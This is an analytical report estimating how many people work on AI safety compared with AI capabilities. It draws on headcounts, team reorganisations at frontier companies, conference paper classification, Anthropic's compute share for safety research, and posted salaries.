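Suppose one person lists 60 safety organisations, another lists 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The first person found 30 of the second person's 50, or 60%. If the second list is a fair sample of the field, the first person probably found about 60% of the field. Since 60 organisations are about 60% of the field, the field has about 100. The two lists together contain 80 different organisations, so about 20 are missing from both.

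The calculation assumes that an organisation on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Lists of safety organisations rarely meet this condition, because their compilers consult the same directories. Suppose the field has 100 organisations and a popular directory covers 60 of them. Two people, working only from the directory, independently pick 48 and 45 of its entries, so they can expect to have 36 in common. The formula then gives 48 × 45 / 36 = 60, which is the size of the directory. The estimate misses the other 40 organisations because they had no chance of appearing on either list.

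In practice, compilers use a directory and then add groups they happen to know, so the estimate would usually fall between 60 and 100. Shared sources make their lists overlap more than they would by chance, which lowers the estimate, so it is safest to treat the result as a minimum.

McAleese's list and AI Watch would be a poor pair because both are likely to include the best-known groups. A better second list would come from a different kind of source, such as the names on safety papers at a large machine learning conference, which could include a professor who has no safety web page. Even this pair would tend to miss company researchers who don't publish.

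If the counter fails to notice that five of the 30 shared organisations in the first example use different names on the two lists, the overlap drops to 25 and the estimate rises from 100 to 120. Converting missing organisations into missing people adds further uncertainty. Twenty missing organisations would add 180 FTEs if they had about nine each, the average for technical organisations on McAleese's list, but only 60 if they had three each. The missing ones are likely to be smaller than average, because large organisations are the easiest to find. Where both lists name individual people, it is better to apply the formula to them directly.

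### Safety staff at frontier companies

McAleese's list includes a total of 85 technical FTEs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Olson's count, published six months later, is about 373 safety staff at those three companies and xAI. Mentat gives about 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI. If those figures are part of Olson's total, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them.

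| Company | McAleese, September 2025 (technical FTEs) | Olson, March 2026, according to Mentat (people) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | About 200 |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind | 70 | About 170, by subtraction |
| xAI | Not listed | 2 or 3 |
| **Total** | **85** | **About 373** |

OpenAI accounts for almost two thirds of the difference. Six months of hiring could hardly have raised its safety staff from 15 to 200, so the two counts must cover different jobs. McAleese says he looked for teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and judged their size partly from the companies' research agendas and publications. Olson writes more broadly of "safety-oriented roles", and her concerns include AI errors and harm to users' mental health. Mentat points out that alignment research is a different job from red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), policy, and trust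 and safety (dealing with abuse of a product), and that the column doesn't define which of these count.

Policy staff explain only a little of the difference. McAleese's non-technical list has ten FTEs at OpenAI and ten at DeepMind, which would raise his total for the companies to 105. Most of the rest are probably people who build and run safeguards for existing products, or researchers who spend only part of their time on safety. When a reader was surprised by how low the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were, McAleese acknowledged that counting part-time contributors could raise them significantly.

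Neither figure is reliable enough to establish how many safety researchers the companies have. McAleese's 85 is the better guide to specialised technical teams, but it is probably too low and is now more than a year old. The 373 comes from what Olson calls "a rough estimate", has no published method, and reaches most readers second-hand because the column is behind a paywall. It mainly suggests that a broad definition gives hundreds of people, not thousands. Replacing 85 with 373 in McAleese's technical total would raise it from 620 to about 910, so the definition used for a few companies can change the estimated size of the whole field by almost half.

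### When companies dissolve or merge their safety teams

Reorganisations make it hard to track the companies' safety staff over time, and OpenAI has had several. It set up its Superalignment team to work out within four years how to ensure the safety of AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said it had about 20 people. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never gave the team the resources it had promised, and disbanded it in less than a year, after both leaders resigned.

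A few months later, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman 2024) quoted a former researcher who said that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had left, reducing their number from about 30 to about 16. AGI means AI that is at least as capable as people at most intellectual tasks. The 16 is close to the 15 that McAleese gave for OpenAI a year later, which gives his number some support if it covers only specialists in the risks of very advanced AI and not everyone with a safety role.

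In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team and moved the members to other parts of the company, according to *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026), which cites the newsletter Platformer. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (Intelligibberish, 2026) says the team had seven members, but the site is anonymous and gives no source for the number.

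Closing a team doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of safety research. If all seven people continued the same work in other departments, the number of safety FTEs stayed the same, and if they all moved to product development, it fell by up to seven. A count based on team lists would show a loss of seven in both cases. An accurate count would require finding out what each person worked on afterward.

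Mergers cause the opposite difficulty. In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader, Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily. Glaese was already head of alignment, according to ThePrint's *OpenAI safety chief Johannes Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle* (2026). A count by department would now be wrong whether it classed everyone who reports to Glaese as safety staff or none of them.

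Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported in August that Achiam had also left, as had the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. It also cited a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reported that at least four prominent employees left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in a single week in February 2026, including Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic.

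These reports show that the leadership of safety work at OpenAI has been unstable, which may well affect the quality of the research. They are weak evidence about how many people do that research. Journalists write about a senior researcher who resigns with a public warning, but seldom about five junior researchers who join the same month, so a tally of news stories will make a growing safety team look as if it is shrinking.

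The published figures for OpenAI also cannot be combined into a trend, because they count different groups. In date order, they are about 20 people on one team, a fall from 30 to 16 among AGI safety staff, 15 technical FTEs, and about 200 people in safety roles of some kind. Treating them as a series would imply that safety staff increased thirteenfold between September 2025 and March 2026, a period in which OpenAI closed one of its safety-related teams. A reliable growth rate for any of these companies would require lists of named people and their research topics from two dates, compiled under the same rules.

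## Counting capabilities researchers and working out the ratio

"Capabilities researchers" can mean at least three groups of very different sizes. The narrowest is the research and engineering staff of the frontier companies. A wider group is everyone who publishes at the main machine-learning conferences, including many academics and researchers at other technology companies. The widest is everyone whose job is to develop AI systems, including a data scientist who predicts late payments for a bank. Each group only roughly contains the narrower ones, because many engineers at frontier companies never publish and many conference authors are students. All three groups include some safety researchers, so someone counting carefully subtracts them before working out a ratio.

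### Technical staff at frontier companies

Private companies rarely say exactly how many people they employ, but Anthropic had to when it prepared to sell shares to the public. It submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to US regulators on 26 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports from the filing that Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026.

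Those totals include salespeople and lawyers. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), published ten days before the filing, describes how AI had changed the company's workforce. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026), 56% of employees work in technical teams, down from 61%. With 5,300 employees, that is about 2,970 people.

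That figure is an upper limit on the number of capabilities researchers at Anthropic, because a company's technical teams usually also include people who build its apps, keep its servers running and defend it against hackers. At Anthropic they presumably include the safety teams too. Counting only the capabilities researchers would require a breakdown by team.

Headcounts for companies that file nothing usually come from outside estimates, and Anthropic's filing makes it possible to check one. *How many employees does Anthropic have?*, a set of quarterly figures from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, gives 1,341 employees for the end of 2024, which is 43% above the number in the filing. The gap is larger for 2023. Revelio Labs gives 729 employees for the last quarter of that year, while *Anthropic招股书里的秘密* (梁, 2026), a Chinese article on the filing, gives 178 for 2023. Outside estimates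 for other fast-growing private companies could be wrong by similar amounts.

Olson's March 2026 column still has the best available total for several companies, more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. If 56% of them were technical, as at Anthropic, that would be about 6,200 people, or 5,800 after subtracting the 373 in safety roles. This can be rounded to 6,000, since the 56% share is an assumption. Google DeepMind's technical share is probably higher, because it can leave much of its selling to the rest of Google. If the share across the four companies were 80%, they would have 8,800 technical staff. The total also leaves out Meta and every Chinese developer, so 6,000 is probably too low for technical staff at all frontier companies, though many of those 6,000 are not researchers.

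### Everyone with a job developing AI

The most careful recent count of the widest group comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026) estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States, or 0.3% of workers, had AI development jobs in March 2026. The count was meant to include people who build AI systems and exclude those who only use AI tools or whose jobs AI may change.

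They first read 1,023 job advertisements and labelled 230 of them as AI development. For each, they asked whether the role needed specialised technical knowledge of AI and whether it contributed directly to developing AI systems. Their written definition requires both, but in the table they used for labelling, a clear yes to the second question was enough. A project manager on an AI product could therefore count.

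Labelling millions of advertisements by hand would have taken too long, so Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita wrote more than 60 rules that gave rough labels automatically. Some rules looked for particular words, so the phrase "build machine learning pipelines" counted in favour and the job title "attorney" counted against. Others used a language model, for example to distinguish a business analyst who helps to develop an AI product from one who makes dashboards. Software then compared where the rules agreed and disagreed, and gave each of 50,000 advertisements a provisional label. They trained a simple statistical classifier on those labels and ran it on all 484.6 million US advertisements in their data, which covered January 2010 to February 2026, and it picked out 1.6 million of them.

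To get from 1.6 million advertisements to 519,000 workers, the study multiplied the number of people employed in each occupation by the share of that occupation's advertisements that were for AI development, then added up the results. About 52% of advertisements for data scientists qualified, so every 10,000 data scientists would add about 5,200 to the total. The share for machine learning engineers was 94%.

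This step assumes that existing jobs in an occupation resemble the advertised ones, which nobody has tested directly for AI roles. If employers advertise AI roles more heavily than others because AI is growing, the method counts too many people. It also misses anyone without an online profile, though few people in this field lack one.

The classifier may also have flagged too many advertisements. On a test set of 108 hand-labelled advertisements, it found 43 of the 45 genuine AI development roles and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 63. One table in the report swaps the 45 and the 63, but the published percentages fit only the totals given here. Genuine roles made up 42% of the test set, whereas the classifier flagged only 0.3% of all advertisements. If it wrongly flagged even one advertisement in a thousand, about 480,000 of the 1.6 million it flagged would be false positives, nearly a third.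 A test on 108 advertisements is far too small to rule that out.

The definition changes the answer much more than any of these errors could. CSET used to count everyone in selected occupations as an AI worker, and that method now gives nearly 28 million people, 54 times the new estimate. Lightcast's *Who is Building the Generative AI We Use?*, an undated page from the company that supplied the data for the new estimate, counts only people in specialised AI engineering occupations and finds about 40,000 in the United States.

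The figure of 519,000 is much too high for most purposes as a count of capabilities researchers. The most common occupations it includes are data scientist and data engineer, and a large share of the people counted are managers, such as vice presidents of engineering. Most of these people probably apply existing methods to their employers' problems, which does little to advance AI capabilities. The figure is useful as an upper limit for the United States.

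### Conference authors and the ratio of 300 to 1

Conference authors are a better match for the word "researcher", but it is harder to find a reliable number for them. The main machine-learning conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Anyone can count their papers, but the number of people depends on how often the same names recur:

authors = papers × average authors per paper ÷ average papers per author.

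A hypothetical set of 12,000 papers with five authors each lists 60,000 names. Those names belong to 40,000 people if the average author appears on 1.5 of the papers, or 30,000 if the average is two. Anyone counting researchers also has to decide whether to include a student who helped with one paper and then left the field. Frontier companies keep some of their research secret, so a count based on papers will miss many of the people whose work matters most to the comparison.

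The figure in circulation for this broader research community is a guess, and it comes from the best-known ratio of capabilities to safety researchers. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, argued that far fewer people worked on alignment than outsiders might think. He wrote that there were "plausibly" 100,000 machine-learning capabilities researchers in the world and 300 alignment researchers, "a factor of ~300:1" (333:1 before rounding).

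The essay's only support for its figure of 100,000 capabilities researchers is that 30,000 people attended ICML. Attendance is a poor measure of capabilities research because recruiters, students who have yet to publish, and safety researchers also attend. Reaching 100,000 means assuming that about 70,000 more capabilities researchers stayed away, and the essay gives no calculation for this. The figure of 300 safety researchers is sounder, as it matches McAleese's 2022 estimate for technical safety. But McAleese counted full-time equivalents, while the 100,000 is a headcount that includes many people who do research for only part of the week. Counting both groups in full-time equivalents would therefore lower the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers.

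In the comments on a forum copy of *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, one reader dropped Aschenbrenner's hedge, "plausibly", called the comparison a "stat", and gave it as a reason for hope. The ratio was a reasonable way to make the point that alignment had very few researchers in early 2023, but it is not a measurement, and both numbers are now more than three years old.

Olson's column implies a ratio of 28 to 1, but that figure can't confirm or refute Aschenbrenner's because it covers only four companies and counts all their other employees, not just researchers.

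### Nine ratios from six counts

The table divides three capabilities counts by three safety counts. The safety counts are McAleese's 85 specialists at three frontier companies, Olson's 373 people in safety roles at four, and McAleese's 620 technical full-time equivalents worldwide. The table uses Aschenbrenner's 100,000 in place of a count of conference authors. Each count has one of three scopes: a few frontier companies, the United States, or the whole world. An asterisk marks a ratio whose two counts differ in scope.

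| Safety count | About 6,000 technical staff at four frontier companies (2026) | About 100,000 machine-learning researchers worldwide (2023 guess) | 519,000 AI development workers in the US (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 FTEs at three frontier companies (2025) | 71 to 1 | 1,200 to 1* | 6,100 to 1* |
| 373 people at four frontier companies (2026) | 16 to 1 | 270 to 1* | 1,400 to 1* |
| 620 FTEs worldwide (2025) | 10 to 1* | 160 to 1 | 840 to 1* |

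The highest ratio is about 600 times the lowest. Most of that spread comes from pairing safety and capabilities counts that differ in scope. The 10 to 1 ratio, for instance, compares safety researchers worldwide, including those at universities and non-profits, with the technical staff of four companies, which makes safety research look much better staffed than it is. The 840 to 1 ratio compares a worldwide safety count with an American capabilities count. Removing just the 50 people at the UK's AI Security Institute from the safety count would raise the ratio to about 910 to 1, and removing everyone else outside the United States would raise it further.

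The three ratios without an asterisk still differ tenfold. The 16 to 1 ratio has the best-matched sides, because both start from Olson's count of the same companies in the same month. It is lower than 28 to 1 because it leaves out non-technical employees. It is probably too low as a comparison of technical staff, because Olson's safety roles may include some policy staff, while the capabilities side has no lawyers or lobbyists. The 71 to 1 ratio is probably too high, because its safety count leaves out people who build safeguards or work on safety part of the time. It also compares a safety count from September 2025 with a staff total from March 2026, and covers one more company on the capabilities side.

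For technical staff at frontier companies, a ratio between 16 and 71 to 1 is a defensible estimate. The ratio for researchers alone may be lower. If, for illustration, only half of the 6,000 do capabilities research and everyone on the safety side does safety research, the range becomes 8 to 35 to 1. The worldwide figure of 160 to 1 is much less certain because it is proportional to the 100,000, which is a guess.

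Dates can matter as much as definitions when a company is growing fast. McAleese put Anthropic's safety staff at 40 FTEs in September 2025. The company had about 2,930 other technical staff a year later, which would make the ratio 73 to 1. But the company tripled in size over that year, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), another Chinese report on the employment study. It would therefore have had about 1,770 employees in September 2025, around 1,000 of them technical, which gives a ratio of about 25 to 1 for that month. The higher ratio excludes every safety researcher Anthropic hired in the meantime.

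### Whether the ratio is widening

If capabilities staff grow at a yearly rate *c* and safety staff at a rate *s*, a headcount ratio that starts at *R*₀ will be

*R* = *R*₀ × ((1 + *c*) / (1 + *s*))^*t*

after *t* years. With safety growing at 21% a year and capabilities at 35%, the ratio grows by 1.35 / 1.21 = 1.116, or about 12% a year. It doubles in ln 2 / ln 1.116 years, which is a little over six. A ratio of 30 to 1 today would be 60 to 1 in early 2033.

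The 21% is the growth rate McAleese fitted to 2010 to 2025. The 35% has a much weaker basis. It is the midpoint of a 30% to 40% range that a reader suggested in a forum comment on McAleese's 2025 count. The reader cited growth at OpenAI from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, growth of more than threefold at Anthropic and DeepMind, and a doubling of machine-learning papers roughly every two years. Over four years, a tenfold rise is 78% a year and a threefold rise is 32%, while doubling every two years is 41% a year. The reader's range fits the papers and the slower companies, but not OpenAI. None of these figures is a count of capabilities researchers, since the company totals include sales staff and the number of papers can rise because each author writes more of them.

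Newer figures suggest faster growth, but they also have problems. Anthropic grew from 940 to 5,300 employees in 21 months, or about 169% a year. But some of those people came from other AI companies, and a researcher who moves from one frontier company to another doesn't add to the field's total. The property firm CBRE counts 751,000 workers with AI skills, up 131% in two years, or 52% a year. The State of AI points out that the wider technology workforce grew by only about 3% over the same period, and that the count relies on self-written profiles. Many of the additional AI workers may be people who already had technology jobs and added AI to their profiles.

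The CSET data do not settle the rate either. AI development's share of US job advertisements fell in 2023 and has risen since 2024, but advertisements show how many people employers want to hire, not how many work for them. A growth rate of 35% is therefore only a working assumption, and the result is sensitive to it:

| Safety growth per year | Capabilities growth per year | Yearly rise in the ratio | Years to double |
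|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 35% | 12% | 6.3 |
| 27% | 35% | 6% | 11 |
| 27% | 30% | 2% | 30 |
| 21% | 52% | 26% | 3.0 |

The 27% is the growth in McAleese's totals between 2022 and 2025. It suits the comparison better than 21% because the evidence for capabilities growth also comes from recent years. Using 27% nearly halves the estimated yearly rise in the ratio. If both groups grew by 30% a year, the ratio would not change. The ratio has probably been widening, but the data are too poor to predict whether it will double in three years or thirty.

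Headcounts may also become a worse guide to how much work each side does. 华尔街见闻 reports that about a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers said in April 2026 that they had hired fewer people because of AI. If other companies follow, the number of capabilities researchers could grow more slowly while capabilities research keeps accelerating.

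## Checking the ratio against papers and computing power

Headcounts depend on knowing or guessing what thousands of people do at work. Papers and computing power provide a check on them that is also imperfect, but for different reasons, because anyone can count papers without knowing their authors' jobs, and a company can add up the computing it uses without a staff list.

If safety makes up a share *p* of the total, the ratio of everything else to safety is (1 − *p*) / *p*, so a share of 6% means about 16 to 1. "Everything else" is broader than capabilities research, since it includes pure theory and applications such as medical imaging.

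### Three ways to classify papers

The easiest way to find safety papers is to search titles and abstracts for keywords. This returns unrelated papers when a keyword has several meanings. For example, "alignment" can refer to a model's aims or to lining up two images. The search also misses safety papers that use other terms.

People can tell the meanings apart by reading each abstract, but this is slow, and two readers may classify the same paper differently. At a minute per abstract, one person would need about 29 working weeks to sort 69,000 papers. Delaney and colleagues sorted only 80 company papers for their 2024 taxonomy, all published between January 2022 and July 2024. They collected safety papers alone, so their total can't be used to calculate a ratio.

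A language model can apply a written definition to that many papers at little cost. The result depends heavily on the definition, and a model that misclassifies one kind of paper will do so every time. Comparing its labels with a second model's reveals only the mistakes the two don't share.

### Safety papers at the main conferences

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover AI and machine learning in general, three cover language processing and three cover AI ethics. They wanted to know whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and found that only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers they identified mention race. Their yearly totals of safety papers are also useful evidence of how fast safety publishing has grown.

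Silva and Oduro sorted the papers in two stages. First, a model used each paper's title and abstract to put it in one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. They instructed it to choose safety or ethics when in doubt, because the second stage could remove papers that didn't belong but could not recover ones already dropped. This produced 3,172 candidate safety papers. Another version of the model then rated how central safety was to each one, and Silva and Oduro dropped those in which it was only a side note, leaving the 2,182.

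| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share | Other papers per safety paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% | 203 |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% | 66 |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% | 24 |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% | 15 |

Safety papers doubled every year on average, while the total number of papers grew by about 24% a year. The 2025 ratio is close to the 16 to 1 ratio for technical staff at four frontier companies, but this is probably a coincidence, since the two ratios cover different people and define safety differently.

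To test the labels, Silva and Oduro had a model from a different family repeat both stages on samples of papers. The two models agreed on 98% of papers in the first stage and 85% in the second. The 85% is less impressive than it sounds, because most candidates pass the second stage and the models would often agree by chance. One of the researchers then judged the disagreements, and sided with the original model in 29 of the 34 cases about whether safety or ethics was central enough to keep a paper. Counting every candidate from the first stage would bring the 2025 share to only about 8% and leave the pattern of growth much the same.

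The definition of safety research makes a bigger difference. Silva and Oduro counted work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems as safety, and work on the robustness of ordinary image classifiers as reliability. Roytburg and Miller had used a broader definition in an earlier study of overlapping conferences. Of the 1,882 papers they called safety that also appear in the newer data, Silva and Oduro's method classified only 27% as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning.

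Even the narrow definition covers much more than extinction risk. Interpretability, red-teaming and training models to behave as intended account for 72% of the safety papers. Only 28 papers in six years were mainly about controlling untrusted models, deceptive behaviour, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk. The study undercounts work on those subjects because it left out preprints, workshops and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks.

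### What companies publish and what they withhold

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They searched a research database for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer", and added papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They then used an OpenAI model to help pick out the papers on "safety and reliability", and found 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities for January 2020 to March 2025.

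Strauss and colleagues also list 2,157 company papers and 6,104 university papers as "all generative AI". These counts seem to exclude the safety papers, because they reach the stated total of 9,439 only when the safety papers are added. If so, safety and reliability papers make up 15.1% of the companies' papers and 11.5% of the universities'. Both shares are well above 6.4%, at least partly because Strauss and colleagues also counted policy research and work on the reliability of products already in use.

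The companies' higher share doesn't show that they put more of their effort into safety. They have commercial reasons to keep capabilities work secret, while publishing safety work costs them little and helps their reputation. The ratio that outsiders see is

published ratio = true ratio × (fraction of capabilities work published ÷ fraction of safety work published).

Suppose a company completes 90 capabilities projects and 10 safety projects, but publishes only 9 of the capabilities projects and 8 of the safety projects. The true ratio is 9 to 1, but the published ratio is about 1.1 to 1, so safety appears to be 47% of the company's research when it is 10%. A much milder bias could explain the difference between companies and universities in the data from Strauss and colleagues. If the companies had withheld about 780 papers on other subjects, a little over a quarter of what they could have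 published, their safety share counting those papers would be the same as the universities'.

In January 2026, Lennart Finke estimated the share of research publications that concerned safety at each of three companies. Finke collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, whose index went back only to 2023. He used a Gemini model to classify whether each item was probably about safety, based on its title, and then fitted a curve to each company's share over time. The share rose at OpenAI and slightly at Google DeepMind, but fell at Anthropic.

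The fall may come from the way Finke collected the posts. A reader pointed out that the program had searched Anthropic's main research page but not its separate alignment site, and gave 15 examples of items that appeared only there. That is a lot compared with a sample of 86, and several are from 2025, so including them would have raised the share in the period when it appeared to fall. Finke agreed that a second version would have to include them.

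The comparison between companies is also weak. A post on a company's front page differs from an entry in an index of papers, and Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its language models, which lowers its safety share. One reader thought the question could not be answered at all from public data, because companies rarely publish what improves their best models. Finke had expected successful results to be published after a delay of about six months, but the reader replied that they usually aren't.

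A company's published safety share is therefore probably an upper limit on the share of its research effort that goes to safety. The true share could be higher, though, because companies can also hold back safety work. Finke had heard from safety researchers at Google DeepMind that permission to publish was hard to get.

### Anthropic's 6%

Records of computing power avoid this bias because they also cover unpublished work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on 17 September 2026, includes figures on how the company divides its computing power. From 13 to 20 July, safety research took about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development, a ratio of about 16 to 1 between other work and safety. Within the part used for AI-led research, safety's share was about 12%.

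The 6% figure uses a strict definition of safety. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic left out work that advances both safety and capabilities, as well as the computing that runs its safety classifiers. The 6% presumably excludes much of the training from human feedback. Anthropic also points out that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model, so a safety team could have many people and still use a small share of the computing.

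It is risky to infer staff numbers from computing power. An interpretability researcher may work for weeks on a small model, while a few dozen engineers run a training job on tens of thousands of chips. Safety's share of computing power can also change sharply from week to week. If a training run that used half of Anthropic's research computing ended and nothing replaced it, the safety share would rise from 6% to 12% with no change in safety research.

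Even a small share of a company's computing can be a lot. Josh You estimates in Epoch AI's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If, for illustration, half of that went to research and development, 6% of that half would be about $23 million a week. Few universities or non-profits could afford that much, so counting people alone probably understates how much of the world's safety research depends on a few companies.

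Outsiders can't yet check the 6%. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures, and it calls computing power "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026). According to a Korean summary, 박정환's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), Anthropic would have to publish its category definitions along with the numbers, and someone would have to rerun the classification on a random sample of the computing.

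Larsen and Dean propose a more thorough system for their plan to slow AI development. Each company would log the chip-hours, chip type, type of work, model and data for every computing job. It would weight the hours by chip type before adding them up, because newer chips do more work per hour. It would then separate capabilities work from the rest and publish the totals. Larsen and Dean think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That might be accurate enough to verify a large cut in capabilities computing, but an error of six percentage points would be as large as Anthropic's whole safety share.

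### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI promised a much larger share when it set up its Superalignment team in July 2023. It said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem the team was working on, over the next four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, the month the team broke up, that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips and that the team's share had never come close to 20%.

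Anthropic's 6% and OpenAI's 20% are hard to compare. Anthropic's figure is a measured share of research computing in a single week and excludes the computing that serves customers. OpenAI's was a promised share of all the computing the company had secured by a particular date, for one branch of safety research. OpenAI also did not say whether the team would receive equal amounts each year or most of the computing near the end, so for the first few years nobody outside the company could have shown that it was breaking its promise.

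A fixed amount of computing also becomes a smaller share of a company's total as the company grows. Josh You estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing grows about threefold a year. At that rate, a fifth of one year's computing is less than 1% of the computing three years later. A promise of 20% of each year's computing would have been far more demanding and easier to check.

### Why safety papers grew faster than the safety workforce

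The number of safety papers at the ten conferences rose eightfold between 2023 and 2025. McAleese's count of technical safety staff only doubled between 2022 and 2025, and the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers has probably widened. These findings are compatible, partly because there were so few safety papers to begin with that even after a 38-fold rise since 2020, there were still 15 other papers for each one.

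Some of the growth also reflects a change in the systems that researchers study. Silva and Oduro counted attacks on image classifiers as reliability research and attacks on large language models as safety research. A researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 would therefore have become a safety author without changing speciality. This may have happened often, because the share of safety papers about attacking models, defending them and related work grew from 18% to 60% over those years.

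Changes in publication habits can raise safety's share of papers even if no researcher changes fields. Suppose there are 30 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, and that each safety researcher publishes one paper a year while each capabilities researcher publishes one every two years. Safety then accounts for one paper in 16, or about 6%. If companies become more secretive and each capabilities researcher publishes only one paper every ten years, safety's share rises to 25%, although the headcount ratio is still 30 to 1.

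The rest of the growth probably comes from people McAleese's list was unlikely to include. If the 1,282 safety papers of 2025 had five authors each, and the average author appeared on one and a half of them, about 4,300 people wrote them. Both averages are guesses, but the result is about seven times McAleese's 620 full-time equivalents. Many of these people must be students and academics who also work on other subjects. If each author spent a quarter of their time on safety, the total would be about 1,070 full-time equivalents, which supports the complaint that the list misses a lot of university research.

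## Measuring the gaps in pay and prestige

People who say that capabilities work pays better than safety work may mean that a company pays its capabilities researchers more than its own safety researchers. Or they may mean that companies pay more than the non-profits, universities and government institutes where many safety researchers work. A researcher who moves from a non-profit to Anthropic's alignment team gets the higher company pay and still works on safety. Donors can raise salaries at non-profits, but they have no say in what companies pay.

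### Whether companies pay both kinds of researcher the same

California and New York require most employers to give a salary range in job advertisements, so part of what AI companies pay is public. A fair comparison of safety and capabilities salaries uses jobs at the same company, advertised at about the same time and open to people with similar experience.

Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Machine Learning (Reinforcement Learning)* advertises a mainly capabilities job on the teams that train Claude to write code, use computers and reason better. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Code RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026) is a narrower version of it, and Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining* is a newer advertisement for the pre-training job described earlier. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Interpretability* advertises a safety job for engineers who build the software researchers use to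 record and alter what happens inside a model. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026) is also for a safety job. The UK's AI Security Institute advertised its research posts in 2025 with pay that depended on seniority.

The table gives the date the employer posted each job, if known, and otherwise a month or year when the advertisement was online.

| Date | Employer and job | Kind of work | Posted yearly salary |
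|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, research posts | Safety | £65,000–£145,000 |
| April 2025 | Anthropic, pre-training engineer | Capabilities | $315,000–$340,000 |
| January 2026 | Anthropic, pre-training engineer | Capabilities | $340,000–$425,000 |
| January 2026 | Anthropic, alignment science | Safety | $315,000–$340,000 |
| 6 March 2026 | Anthropic, alignment science | Safety | $350,000–$500,000 |
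| 20 March 2026 | Anthropic, reinforcement learning engineer | Capabilities | $500,000–$850,000 |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, interpretability engineer | Safety | $315,000–$560,000 |
| 12 May 2026 | OpenAI, alignment oversight researcher | Safety | $250,000–$445,000 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, pre-training engineer | Capabilities | $350,000–$850,000 |
| June 2026 | OpenAI, misalignment researcher | Safety | $295,000–$445,000 |
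| 11 June 2026 | Anthropic, code reinforcement learning engineer | Capabilities | $500,000–$850,000 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, agent safety researcher | Safety | $380,000–$500,000 |
| Undated | Anthropic, interpretability scientist | Safety | $350,000–$850,000 |

In January 2026, Anthropic's salary range for new hires in alignment science ended at $340,000, where the range for pre-training began. The midpoint of the pre-training range was 17% higher than that of the alignment range. In March, the alignment range ended at $500,000, where the range for reinforcement learning began, and the reinforcement learning midpoint was 59% higher.

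Interpretability doesn't fit this pattern. The interpretability scientist's job has the same pay range as pre-training, and so does a research job on the Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. In January 2026, Anthropic also gave the pre-training range to a job for which it preferred candidates with some knowledge of interpretability. Anthropic therefore seems to set pay by job, with reinforcement learning at the top and alignment science near the bottom, rather than using separate scales for safety and capabilities.

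The order of advertised pay has also changed over time. Anthropic advertised a range of $315,000 to $340,000 for pre-training engineers in April 2025, while an older, undated advertisement for alignment science went up to $690,000. Someone comparing those two would have concluded that Anthropic paid its safety researchers more.

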